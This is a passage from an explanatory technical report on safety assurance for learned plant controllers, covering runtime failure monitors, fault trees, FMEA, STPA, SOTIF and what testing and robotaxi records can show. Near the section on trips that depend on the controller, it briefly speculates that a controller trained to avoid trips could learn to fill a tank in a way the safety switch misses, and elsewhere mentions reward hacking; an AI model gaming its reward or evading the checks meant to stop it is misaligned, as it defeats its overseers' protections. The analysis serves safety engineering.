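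This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Readings taken two seconds apart are not exchangeable because each resembles the one before, so the example uses whole runs. If a new customer changes the pattern of demand, the new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones, and false alarms can become much more common.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, observed such an increase in false alarms with simulated robot arms. They set one failure detector's threshold to stop 5% of successful runs, but it stopped 26.5% on tasks not used to develop it. *SAFECAST* (2026) reduces this problem by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes, but does not restore the guarantee for other kinds of change.

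The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it while detecting nothing. Repeated checks need a correction, because 100 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives a sequential test that can limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run when monitoring learned barrier functions.

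### Detection rates in closed-loop tests

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors on learned controllers for six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and walking robots. The main results cover noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. The table gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the steps after a fault. The delays are for a stricter threshold, at which the detector flags about 5% of normal steps.

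| Detector | Normal steps flagged | Delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative sum on each reading | 50.5% | 183 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.5% | 53 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 27 |
| Error in predicting the next state | 24.0% | 12 |
| Best detector | 12.8% | 11 |

The best detector uses one model to predict the next state from the current state and command, and another to work backwards. It averages its score over 20 steps. A version without the backward model did about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. The detectors at the bottom of the table all compare a prediction with what happened next. The cumulative sum probably did badly because it tracked the readings themselves, which vary a great deal during a normal run. On the tank, by contrast, it tracked a discrepancy that should stay near zero.

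Even at 12.8%, this detector would flag about 5,500 of the 43,200 steps that a controller acting every two seconds takes in a day. Many of those flags would belong to the same alarm, but that is still a lot for a tank controller that fails dangerously only about once in three years. The test was also easier than real service in one respect, because the researchers added three of the four faults to recordings after the runs, so the controller never reacted to the bad readings. Only the fourth fault, a stuck actuator, affected the run itself.

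Mittag and colleagues also found that eight of the 15 detectors seemed to detect a fault in fault-free recordings, because their scores changed over the course of a normal run. They corrected for this by comparing each faulty run with a normal one at the same point in the run. Published results without such a correction may overstate how well the detectors work.

High scores can hide frequent false alarms in other ways. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple detector on the internal signals of a robot controller. Given a moment shortly before a failure and an ordinary moment from the failed runs, the detector rated the first as riskier 97% of the time. Yet it issued 3.3 warnings per run when nothing blocked the camera's view. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 such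 runs. The 97% figure is probably optimistic, because the detector was tested on tasks and starting positions it had seen in training. Disagreement between the robot's actions on slightly altered images predicted failure no better than chance.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms a robot can afford if each alarm makes it stop and start again. For one of their robot controllers, 13.7% of runs fail, or 0.159 failures for every success. Stopping a failure at once saves time worth about 0.23 of a reset. A false alarm costs a reset and another attempt, about 1.3 resets in all. The break-even rate is then

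0.159 × 0.23 / 1.3 ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8% of successful runs, even for a detector that catches every failure immediately. A real detector that watched for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but late, so its break-even rate was only 1%. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and using it cost more than ignoring it. Failure in these tests cost only time, whereas an overflow could kill people and would justify many more false alarms. On the other hand, the tank's controller fails far less often.

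### Adelard's case against relying on monitors

Adelard advises that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" to catch errors on unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that learns what is normal from the training data has the same gaps as the data. One that uses the model's confidence depends on a model that may be wrong, and that confidence should not be treated as a probability in a reliability calculation. Adelard prefers to make the model itself more robust and examine the consequences of such errors in the hazard analysis.

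The results support this argument most clearly for monitors that use the model's own signals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a network that located runways in images of landing approaches. With heavy random noise added, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and a monitor of its internal signals caught only about 6% of those errors. A much simpler monitor, which compared properties such as brightness and sharp edges with those of the training images, caught all the errors by rejecting every image, which is reasonable for images that noisy.

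Dario and colleagues combined both monitors with a check that the aircraft was on a normal approach path. On ordinary test images, the combination caught about half of the network's errors and wrongly rejected 31% of all images. If a monitor caught half of the tank controller's dangerous failures, overflows would fall from once in 3,300 years to once in 6,700. That is a worthwhile improvement, but giving the trip three voting switches would reduce overflows further, even allowing for shared failures.

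The argument is weaker against monitors that compare predictions with real outcomes, because each outcome is new evidence from outside the model. These monitors did best in the tests by Mittag and colleagues, and the slippery floor did affect the prediction error. They still need good predictions, which for a simple plant can come from physics. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators and plant operators who studied AI for detecting anomalies similarly suggested checking its output against fixed rules or physics models.

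### Changed inputs, worse performance and reduced safety

An alarm about unfamiliar inputs does not mean the controller is performing badly. When Dario and colleagues added thick artificial fog to the runway images, their image monitor rejected 95% of them, but the network was still right on 71% of the foggy images, compared with 80% of the originals.

Safety can also change without any change in the inputs or in how well the controller works. Four events at the tank give four different sets of answers:

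| Event | Have the controller's inputs changed? | Is the level further from its target? | Is an overflow more likely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand settles at a new, steady rate that the controller handles well | Yes | No | No |
| An update makes the level wander between 45% and 55% | Slightly | Yes | Hardly |
| The controller's level sensor reads low | No, it still reads 50% | Yes, but the display does not show it | Yes |
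| The trip's level switch sticks | No | No | Yes |

An input monitor would probably raise an alarm for the harmless change in demand and miss the stuck switch, which is the most dangerous of the four. Technicians can find the stuck switch only by testing the trip, and they need the dipstick or the outflow model to find the drifting sensor. Tracking only how closely the displayed level matches its target would reveal neither fault.

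### When the right action is never revealed

A controller's commands are harder to judge than a demand forecast, which can be checked the next day. Operators see only the result of the command the plant received, not what other commands would have done. If a valve opens to 60% and the level stays normal, 50% might still have been better, and a later command may have corrected a mistake.

Dangerous failures are clear evidence, but they are too rare to reveal a decline quickly. If the controller's rate of dangerous failures triples from 0.3 to 0.9 a year, there is still a 41% chance that none occurs in the first year. Engineers can instead apply the cumulative-sum test to a more frequent event, such as the level passing 70%, provided that this event becomes more common when dangerous failures do.

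When a monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over, nobody can tell whether the alarm was necessary, because the learned controller is no longer in control. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by saving the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every few steps. They then restarted from these saved points 128,340 times, either letting the controller carry on or running a scripted recovery. Only 14 of one robot's 66 failed runs had a saved point from which carrying on would probably have worked at least half the time. With the scripted recovery, 33 did. The last such point usually came early in the run, but the detector that watched for lack of progress raised its alarm on failed runs at step 133 of 220 on average. The usual measures count such an alarm as a correct detection even if it comes too late to save the run.

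Engineers can load a tank's recorded state into a simulator and try other commands there, since they cannot replay that moment on the real tank. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system. For example, Jäger and colleagues tested a delivery robot that strayed much further from its path on real ground than in simulation.

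## Fault trees and failure modes that cannot be listed

Engineers cannot monitor everything in a plant, so they need to know which combinations of faults could cause an accident and how likely each is. Their usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the faults that would cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave astronauts such a poor chance of reaching the Moon and returning safely that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted numerical risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

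### A fault tree for the tank

Analysts start with the top event, here an overflow of the tank. They ask what would directly cause it, then what would cause each of those causes, and stop at basic events, which they do not break down further. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

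Suppose that since the earlier calculations, the tank's owners have retrained the controller, which now gives a dangerous command only once in 100 years, and have given the trip its own shut-off valve. But technicians now test the trip half as often, so a broken part goes unnoticed for twice as long, and the trip fails on two demands in a thousand instead of one.

| Event | Cause | Frequency or probability |
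| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank overflows | Dangerous command AND trip fails | To be calculated |
| Trip fails | Level switch sticks OR shut-off valve sticks | 2 × 10⁻³ per demand |
| Dangerous command | Basic event | 10⁻² a year |
| Level switch sticks | Basic event | 1.6 × 10⁻³ per demand |
| Shut-off valve sticks | Basic event | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand |

To solve the tree, analysts look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Write C for the dangerous command, S for the sticking switch and V for the sticking valve. Then

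overflow = C AND (S OR V) = (C AND S) OR (C AND V),

so the minimal cut sets are {C, S} and {C, V}. All three events together would also cause an overflow, but that set is not minimal, because it would still be enough without S or without V.

If the events are independent, analysts multiply within each cut set and add the results:

10⁻² × 1.6 × 10⁻³ + 10⁻² × 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ overflows a year,

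or one in 50,000 years. The sum counts the cases in which both the switch and the valve stick twice, but they are so rare that this hardly matters. Only one event in each cut set can be a yearly frequency, because the product of two frequencies is not a frequency. The trip's faults therefore enter as probabilities that a part is already broken when the plant needs it.

The cut sets are useful even without numbers, and *An introduction to fault tree analysis* treats them as a separate, qualitative result. A cut set with one member is a fault that can cause the accident by itself, so designers usually look for single-member sets first.

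### One sensor in two branches

Suppose the signal from the controller's level sensor also operates the trip's switch. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, which happens once in 1,000 years, it defeats both. With L for this fault, the tree becomes

overflow = (C OR L) AND (S OR V OR L).

L satisfies both brackets, so {L} is a minimal cut set by itself. The overflow frequency is

10⁻³ + 2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻³ a year,

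about fifty times higher than with separate sensors. The sensor accounts for 98% of it, so improving the controller or the trip's valve would make almost no difference.

Analysts find this cut set only if they recognise that both branches contain the same sensor. Suppose two people draw one branch each and give the fault two different names, with a probability of 10⁻³ on the trip's side. The calculation then treats one fault as two independent ones and gives

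(10⁻² + 10⁻³) × (2 × 10⁻³ + 10⁻³) = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about thirty times too low.

Some shared causes, such as a mistake in a maintenance procedure, do not appear on a plant drawing. Analysts represent them by adding a basic event for the failure of a whole group of components, and often estimate its probability with the beta factor. They have to decide which components belong to the group, and that decision can matter more than anything else in the tree.

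*International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes how six organisations independently modelled the same imaginary reactor with a digital protection system. The organisations chose different groups of components that could fail from a shared cause, which led to "an extreme variability of results". They had to agree on a common definition of these groups before they could learn much from the rest of the comparison. One of the largest differences came from whether they assumed that the protection system's two subsystems could fail from a shared cause.

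### Ordinary software in a fault tree

Aviation's recommended practice leaves software mistakes out of fault trees. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers assign probabilities to hardware failures and rely on disciplined development to keep mistakes out of the software. Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate in the ordinary sense.

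Nuclear risk analysts want to include software in their fault trees, but they have little data. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), prepared by Idaho National Laboratory, examines 1,580 event reports that US plants filed from 2016 to 2023. A keyword search found 206 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 43 of them as failures of digital instruments or controls. Hardware caused 23 and software caused 20. Digital failures caused 19 of the unexpected reactor trips in those years, or about 5.6%.

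The digital share of all reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023. The number of digital events increased only from five to eight, while the total number of reports fell by more than half. Of the 20 software failures, nine came from errors in design or modelling, ten from incorrect logic, configuration or set points, and one from an inadequate procedure.

The researchers also searched a wider industry database and found 636 possible digital failures between 1997 and 2023. Software played a part in 178 of them, and 109 of those (61%) had no known cause. The share was even higher for hardware, at 433 of 489 (89%), so the software figure is not evidence that software failures are especially hard to explain. The researchers attribute the unknown causes to thin records.

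When records show only that a processor stopped working, and not why, analysts can put that event in a fault tree but cannot tell whether the same cause would stop the other processors. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, add that the databases do not consistently record operating hours or the number of demands, so analysts cannot turn the failure counts into rates.

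Specialists disagree about whether to assign probabilities to software mistakes. According to an Electric Power Research Institute white paper summarised by the NRC, engineers generally think that nobody can quantify a mistake specific to one design, while risk analysts are willing to estimate its likelihood from data, models and expert judgement.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, took the risk analysts' approach and added software failures to the fault tree of a reactor trip system with four divisions. They estimated the probabilities of these failures from the mistakes people tend to make during software development. In the results, the main cause of system failure was several control rods jamming mechanically at the same time, and shared software failures contributed very little. This is reassuring if the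 software estimates are right, but the method produces only rough estimates, for software with very little test data.

Fault trees also represent timing poorly. Porthin and colleagues consider them practical for protection systems, partly because such a system starts a safety function and does not then adjust to the plant's response, whereas a controller keeps adjusting. With nothing draining, a fully open inlet valve takes 56 seconds to raise the tank's level from 50% to the trip point, so ten seconds at full opening would be harmless starting from 50% but would set off the trip starting from 85%. Methods that model such sequences exist, but they need even more numbers that nobody has.

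### Why a learned controller is harder to analyse

A fault tree needs a finite list of basic events with reasonably stable frequencies. A relay fits this well because it can stick open or stick closed, and maintenance records show how often each happens. A learned controller's errors do not form such a list. Takami and colleagues trained one that had only five possible valve movements but made 30 choices a minute, so one minute allows 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, sequences. Whether a sequence is wrong depends on the level and the demand at the time. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify all the possible actions of a fully autonomous AI, let alone determine which of them are safe.

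Ordinary software can also produce a vast number of outputs, but engineers can trace its parts back to requirements and ask what would happen if one part were wrong. The parameters of a neural network do not correspond to requirements in this way.

The frequencies are just as troublesome. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability of each input, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Training determines w, but the surroundings determine P, so the frequency of dangerous commands changes with the mix of inputs.

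Pai nevertheless puts a trained component into a fault tree, for a system that warns pilots if they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The component must not fail to confirm a sign on more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. It confirms a sign if its neural network detects the sign in at least six of 12 camera images. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in seven or more of the 12 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit.

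Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not independent. Suppose one sign in ten is dirty, and the network misses dirty signs in every image but never misses clean ones. It still misses the sign in 10% of images, but it also misses 10% of signs entirely, which is 500 times the limit. Pai uses the independence assumption only to set requirements, and says engineers must then test the component on realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable as long as the tests count missed signs as well as missed images.

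### Treating every wrong command as one event

The usual reply to the listing problem is that a fault tree does not need to distinguish between wrong commands. An overflow requires only that too much liquid enter the tank, so analysts can combine every command with that effect into one basic event. They already do this for hardware when they write "relay fails" without listing every way a relay can break. The NRC mentions a similar option for conventional digital systems, using "surrogate events" to set an upper limit on the effects of a failure on the plant.

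If nobody knows how often the controller will fail, analysts can also assume the worst by giving a dangerous command a probability of 1 and basing the whole safety claim on the trip. Adelard accepts arguments of this type, in which other components prevent the harm an AI component could cause.

A probability of 1 has to refer to some period, though, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Dangerous commands | Overflows if the trip fails on 2 demands in 1,000 |
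| --- | --- |
| Once in 100 years | Once in 50,000 years |
| Once a year | Once in 500 years |
| Once a month | Once in 42 years |
| Once a day | Once in 16 months |

A rule can limit how often the learned controller places demands on the trip. Suppose the trip also disconnects the controller, and operators may not reconnect it until engineers have completed an investigation that takes at least a month. The controller can then cause no more than about 12 demands a year, however bad it is.

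The trip may still not be reliable enough. If there is one dangerous command a year and the tank may overflow only once in 50,000 years, the trip must fail on no more than one demand in 50,000. ONR limits the claim for a single computer-based safety system to one failure in 10,000 demands, so the owners would probably need a second protection of a different kind. They would also need evidence that the controller normally works, because a plant that trips every month is not worth running.

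A physical limit is sometimes better than a trip. An overflow pipe that can carry the full inlet flow to a spare basin would prevent a spill whatever the controller commanded, unless the pipe was blocked. Adelard suggests physically limiting the flow a valve can allow, but expects safety arguments based on such limits to work only for simple outputs or physically confined machines. These arguments would hold even if a random number generator replaced the AI, so the owners must separately show that using AI is worthwhile.

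### When the trip cannot carry the claim

Some systems have no independent trip. A car in traffic cannot always stop safely, so a wrong command may cause an accident by itself. If analysts give that command a probability of 1, the tree predicts an accident, which does not help anyone decide whether the car is safe enough to use.

A trip may also protect against only one kind of harm. Closing the inlet valve would make the tank more likely to run dry, which might cause a pump downstream to overheat. The owners need another fault tree for that event and probably another protection.

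A trip that looks independent may use information from the learned controller. Bansal and colleagues analyse such connections with a more general version of a fault tree, in which a fault in one function passes to the next with some probability instead of always doing so. Suppose the tank's trip adjusts its threshold using the controller's estimate of the liquid's density, and one dangerous command in ten comes with an estimate bad enough to disable the trip. This connection alone would cause

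10⁻² × 0.1 = 10⁻³ overflows a year,

as many as the shared sensor.

Even without a connection, the controller can bring the plant into a state in which the trip works badly. The calculation for the tank used the trip's average failure probability, but the correct formula is

overflows per year = dangerous commands per year × P(trip fails, given a dangerous command).

Suppose that very fast filling whips up foam, and that the float in the level switch often sinks into it instead of rising. If one dangerous command in ten fills the tank that fast, and the trip then fails half the time, its failure probability over all dangerous commands is

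0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.052.

The tank overflows about once in 1,900 years instead of once in 50,000. An older controller that filled the tank gently might never have revealed the problem, so the trip could have an excellent record.

Training could make such cases more common. If the reward penalised trips and the simulator modelled the foam, a controller could raise its score by filling the tank in a way the level switch fails to detect. This is speculative for a process plant, but training would discourage it only if the reward also penalised the resulting overflow.

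A claim that allows for any command therefore has to use the trip's failure probability in the worst state the controller could create. Engineers could probably calculate this for the tank, which has one inlet valve and a known maximum flow. In a plant with hundreds of interacting valves, they would again need a list of states that nobody can complete.

### Failure mode analysis for trained components

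Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with the parts instead of the accident. Analysts list the ways each part can fail, with the causes and effects of each. They score each failure on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide what to fix first. A stuck level switch that scores 9, 2 and 8 out of 10 has a risk priority number of 144. The number ranks failures only roughly, so 144 does not mean twice the risk of 72.

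It would make little sense to list the failure modes of each neuron in a network. Analysts can instead treat the steps of building and using the controller as the parts:

| Step | Possible fault | Possible effect at the tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Few records of sudden falls in demand | The valve closes too late |
| Writing the reward | No penalty for overflow | The controller fills too close to the brim |
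| Installing the controller | The plant's sensor uses a different scale from the simulator's | The controller aims for the wrong level |
| Updating the controller | The new training data omit older examples | The controller loses an ability it had before |

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, catalogues failures that can help fill in such a table. They include deliberate attacks and unintentional failures such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Adelard similarly proposes using known AI problems, such as data drift, as guidewords, which are prompts that analysts apply to each part of a system in turn. It expects the list of guidewords to grow with experience, so analysts would have to repeat the exercise.

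This kind of analysis is good at finding mistakes that a fault tree would show only as the single event "dangerous command". It is weaker on combinations of faults, because analysts usually consider one at a time. It also does not reveal which inputs the finished controller will get wrong.

### Unsafe control without a broken part

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find how accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions and look for scenarios that could lead to those actions.

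Zhang and colleagues list the four types of unsafe control action in the method. At the tank, they could be:

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The controller does not act when it should | It leaves the valve open after demand falls |
| It acts when it should not | It opens the valve wide at a level of 85% |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts to close the valve only after the trip point |
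| It stops too soon or continues too long | It starts to close the valve but stops halfway |

Analysts ask the same questions about people. An operator might reconnect the learned controller too soon after a trip, or an engineer might install an update before anyone has tested it. A fault tree can include these actions, but STPA prompts analysts to look for them.

The four types partly solve the listing problem by giving analysts a short set of questions that covers many different wrong commands. But analysts still cannot list the situations that could produce those commands. They can look for the cause in a written controller's rules, but even if they examine a learned controller's sensors, training data and reward, they may not find out which inputs will produce a wrong command.

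STPA does not produce probabilities, so some analysts combine it with fault trees. Zhang and colleagues add the unsafe control actions to a tree as basic events and search for small minimal cut sets. They also draw redundant channels in the control diagram from the start, because analysts using standard STPA add them later and may overlook a failure the channels share.

### What a comparison of the methods found

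Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart try all three methods in three groups of seven. Each group used a different method on each of three systems, which controlled train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups reported, such as a rule that the train doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

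| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced almost twice as many requirements as fault tree analysis. It took longer, but the students still found about 45% more requirements per minute with it. They found only about 10% more per minute with STPA than with FMEA.

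These are counts of requirements, not hazards, and nobody knows how many a perfect analysis would have found. The comparison is also a poor fit for fault trees, which analysts normally use to explain a particular accident and calculate its probability, not to write software requirements. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only nine group reports by students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. It is also not direct evidence about learned controllers, because all three systems used conventional software.

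Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite another comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake and found hazards that the standard aviation process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson invented STPA, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

### Hazards without a malfunction

The automotive standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but a function is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera system may work as designed but be unable to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee.

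Engineers using the standard look for weaknesses in the design, called functional insufficiencies, and for the situations that expose them, called triggering conditions. They classify each scenario as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They aim to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

This way of thinking fits the tank's learned controller well. Suppose its dangerous commands all come from sudden falls in demand, which happen three times a year, and it mishandles one in 300 of them. Analysts can replace the basic event "dangerous command" with an AND gate that has two inputs, the fall in demand and the controller's weakness:

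3 × 1/300 = 10⁻² dangerous commands a year.

If new customers raise the number of sudden falls in demand to 30 a year, the tree gives 0.1 dangerous commands a year and one overflow in 5,000 years. The plant's engineers can count these falls and correct the estimate long before the controller has failed often enough to reveal the change. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites extensions of fault tree analysis for SOTIF hazards.

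The improvement applies only to triggering conditions that engineers have already found. ISO 21448 explicitly calls for a search for others, but no analysis can show that the search is complete.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Fault trees are one part of probabilistic risk assessment, which follows possible accidents from cause to consequence and estimates how likely each is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues propose a version for general-purpose AI systems. Analysts work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, trace how each could lead to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of those scenarios. They also record the reasoning behind each estimate so that others can challenge it.

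This approach can include harms far beyond a single plant, such as the misuse of a widely available model, which a fault tree for one piece of equipment would leave out. Breaking a scenario into steps also makes disagreements easier to locate, since two experts may agree on every step but one. But many of the probabilities come from judgement, because nobody has a long record of the events, and readers can't tell a judged probability from a measured one once it is in a calculation. Analysts can make the difference visible by reporting a range. For example, an expert who believes the tank's controller will give a dangerous command somewhere between once a year and once in 1,000 years should expect an overflow between once in 500 years and once in 500,000 years.

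## What tests, service records and proofs can show, and what regulators accept

A controller is not ready for approval if its rate of dangerous commands could be anywhere from once a year to once in 1,000 years. To narrow that range, engineers can run the controller and count its failures, or prove mathematically that it will never do certain things. Regulators then decide how much of the safety claim each kind of evidence can support.

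### How much testing a claim needs

Let a controller fail at a constant average rate of λ per hour, with failures in different hours independent of each other. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λn).

If the controller's constant failure rate λ were 3/n per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure would be e^(−3), or about 0.05. A record of n failure-free hours therefore supports a rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n. The same rule works when n counts demands instead of hours.

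| Claim | Failure-free experience needed |
| --- | --- |
| The tank's trip fails on fewer than 2 demands in 1,000 | 1,500 demands |
| A safety system meets ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| The tank's controller gives a dangerous command less than once in 100 years | 300 years |
| An aircraft system meets the "major" limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| An aircraft system meets the "catastrophic" limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

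Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years to support the last claim. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing cannot establish such low failure rates even for ordinary software. They also found that models extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults would need impractical amounts of testing. The Airbus A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours with one known case of the flaw that injured passengers on Qantas flight 72. That record supports an upper bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 170 times the catastrophic limit.

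A thousand computers, each simulating the tank a thousand times faster than real time, could cover three billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply to the real tank only if the simulator included everything that could cause a failure even once in a billion hours. Confirming that by experiment would require running real tanks for about three billion hours.

### What earlier evidence can add

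Engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. Bayesian methods use this knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities as results come in.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, then after t failure-free hours the chance of surviving another s hours is

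t / (t + s).

A tank controller that has run for ten years without failing therefore has an even chance of running for ten more, and a 9% chance of running for another 100. Assessors who start with more confidence in the controller will calculate higher chances. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that a modest test can leave assessors confident of an extremely low failure rate only if they were almost as confident of it before the test.

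Later work by the same research group asks assessors for less. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only one belief, for example that they are 90% sure the controller gives a dangerous command no more than once in 1,000 years. The method then assumes the worst about everything they left unstated. If the owners need a rate no higher than once in 100 years, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above that limit. With θ for the starting confidence, the doubt left after n clean years is

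(1 − θ)e^(−0.01n) / [θe^(−0.001n) + (1 − θ)e^(−0.01n)].

| Starting confidence | Clean years needed to reach 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 327 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 94% | 21 |

If earlier evidence gives 90% confidence, it saves more than 200 of the 300 years of testing that the simple rule requires. At 50% confidence it saves none, because the method's worst-case assumption adds more testing than the weak belief removes.

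The argument then depends on where the starting confidence came from. For a written controller, it could come from reviews that trace each line of code to a requirement. A learned controller has no such lines, so its owners would have to rely on simulation, the record of similar controllers or a proof. In 2020, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars, where a company that says it was 90% sure before the first mile likewise has to explain why.

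### When past hours stop counting

Both calculations assume that future conditions will resemble past ones. If 100 identical tanks have run for ten years without a dangerous command, those 1,000 tank-years support a rate below one dangerous command per 333 tank-years. If only sudden falls in demand cause dangerous commands, and such falls become ten times as common, the same record supports only a rate below one per 33 tank-years.

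Engineers could work this out because they knew which input mattered. Three falls a year in each tank add up to 3,000 falls handled correctly over the ten years, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 falls, however demand changes later. If the change brings a kind of input that never occurred during those ten years, the record contains no tests of it and can't support a failure rate for it.

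Retraining causes a different problem, because the clean years were recorded with the old version. If the owners retrain once a year, each version runs for only 100 tank-years. Its own record can then support only a rate below once in 33 years, even if every year is clean. The old record still has some value if there is reason to think the new version is at least as good. But if assessors are only 90% sure of that, more clean years with the old version cannot remove the other 10% of doubt.

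Engineers can use these formulas for a learned controller only if they treat its failures as random, as Adelard suggests. The resulting number applies only to one version in one set of conditions, and a safety case should state both.

### What robotaxi mileage supports

Driverless taxis have by far the largest service record of any learned controller whose mistakes can kill. US roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. Using the slightly lower rate of the time, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

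Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles of driving. Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were few such crashes. In a separate study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

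Waymo was involved in both studies, and the human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. Still, the insurance claims and police reports come from outside the company, and Waymo's cars did better on two different measures. It is reasonable to conclude that they injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did on those streets.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. By the end of September 2025, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a person at the wheel, and its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In both, other vehicles ran into the Waymo car. Two crashes in 127 million miles is a rate of 1.6 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.7, which includes rates far below the national average and several times above it. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported that autumn, the total would have reached about 250 million by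 late November 2026. That would narrow the interval, but not enough to establish whether Waymo's rate is better or worse than the average.

Pooling all the miles also hides differences between software versions. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks, or about 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles alone would support only an upper limit of 17 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem until a child was hurt.

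If the cars average 20 miles an hour, 250 million miles is about 12.5 million hours. An accident type that had never occurred in that time would have a rate below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but that upper bound is some 240 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Service records can show more for robotaxis because they are compared with human drivers, who set an easier standard. The average American rate is nearly 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, assuming a speed of 30 miles an hour.

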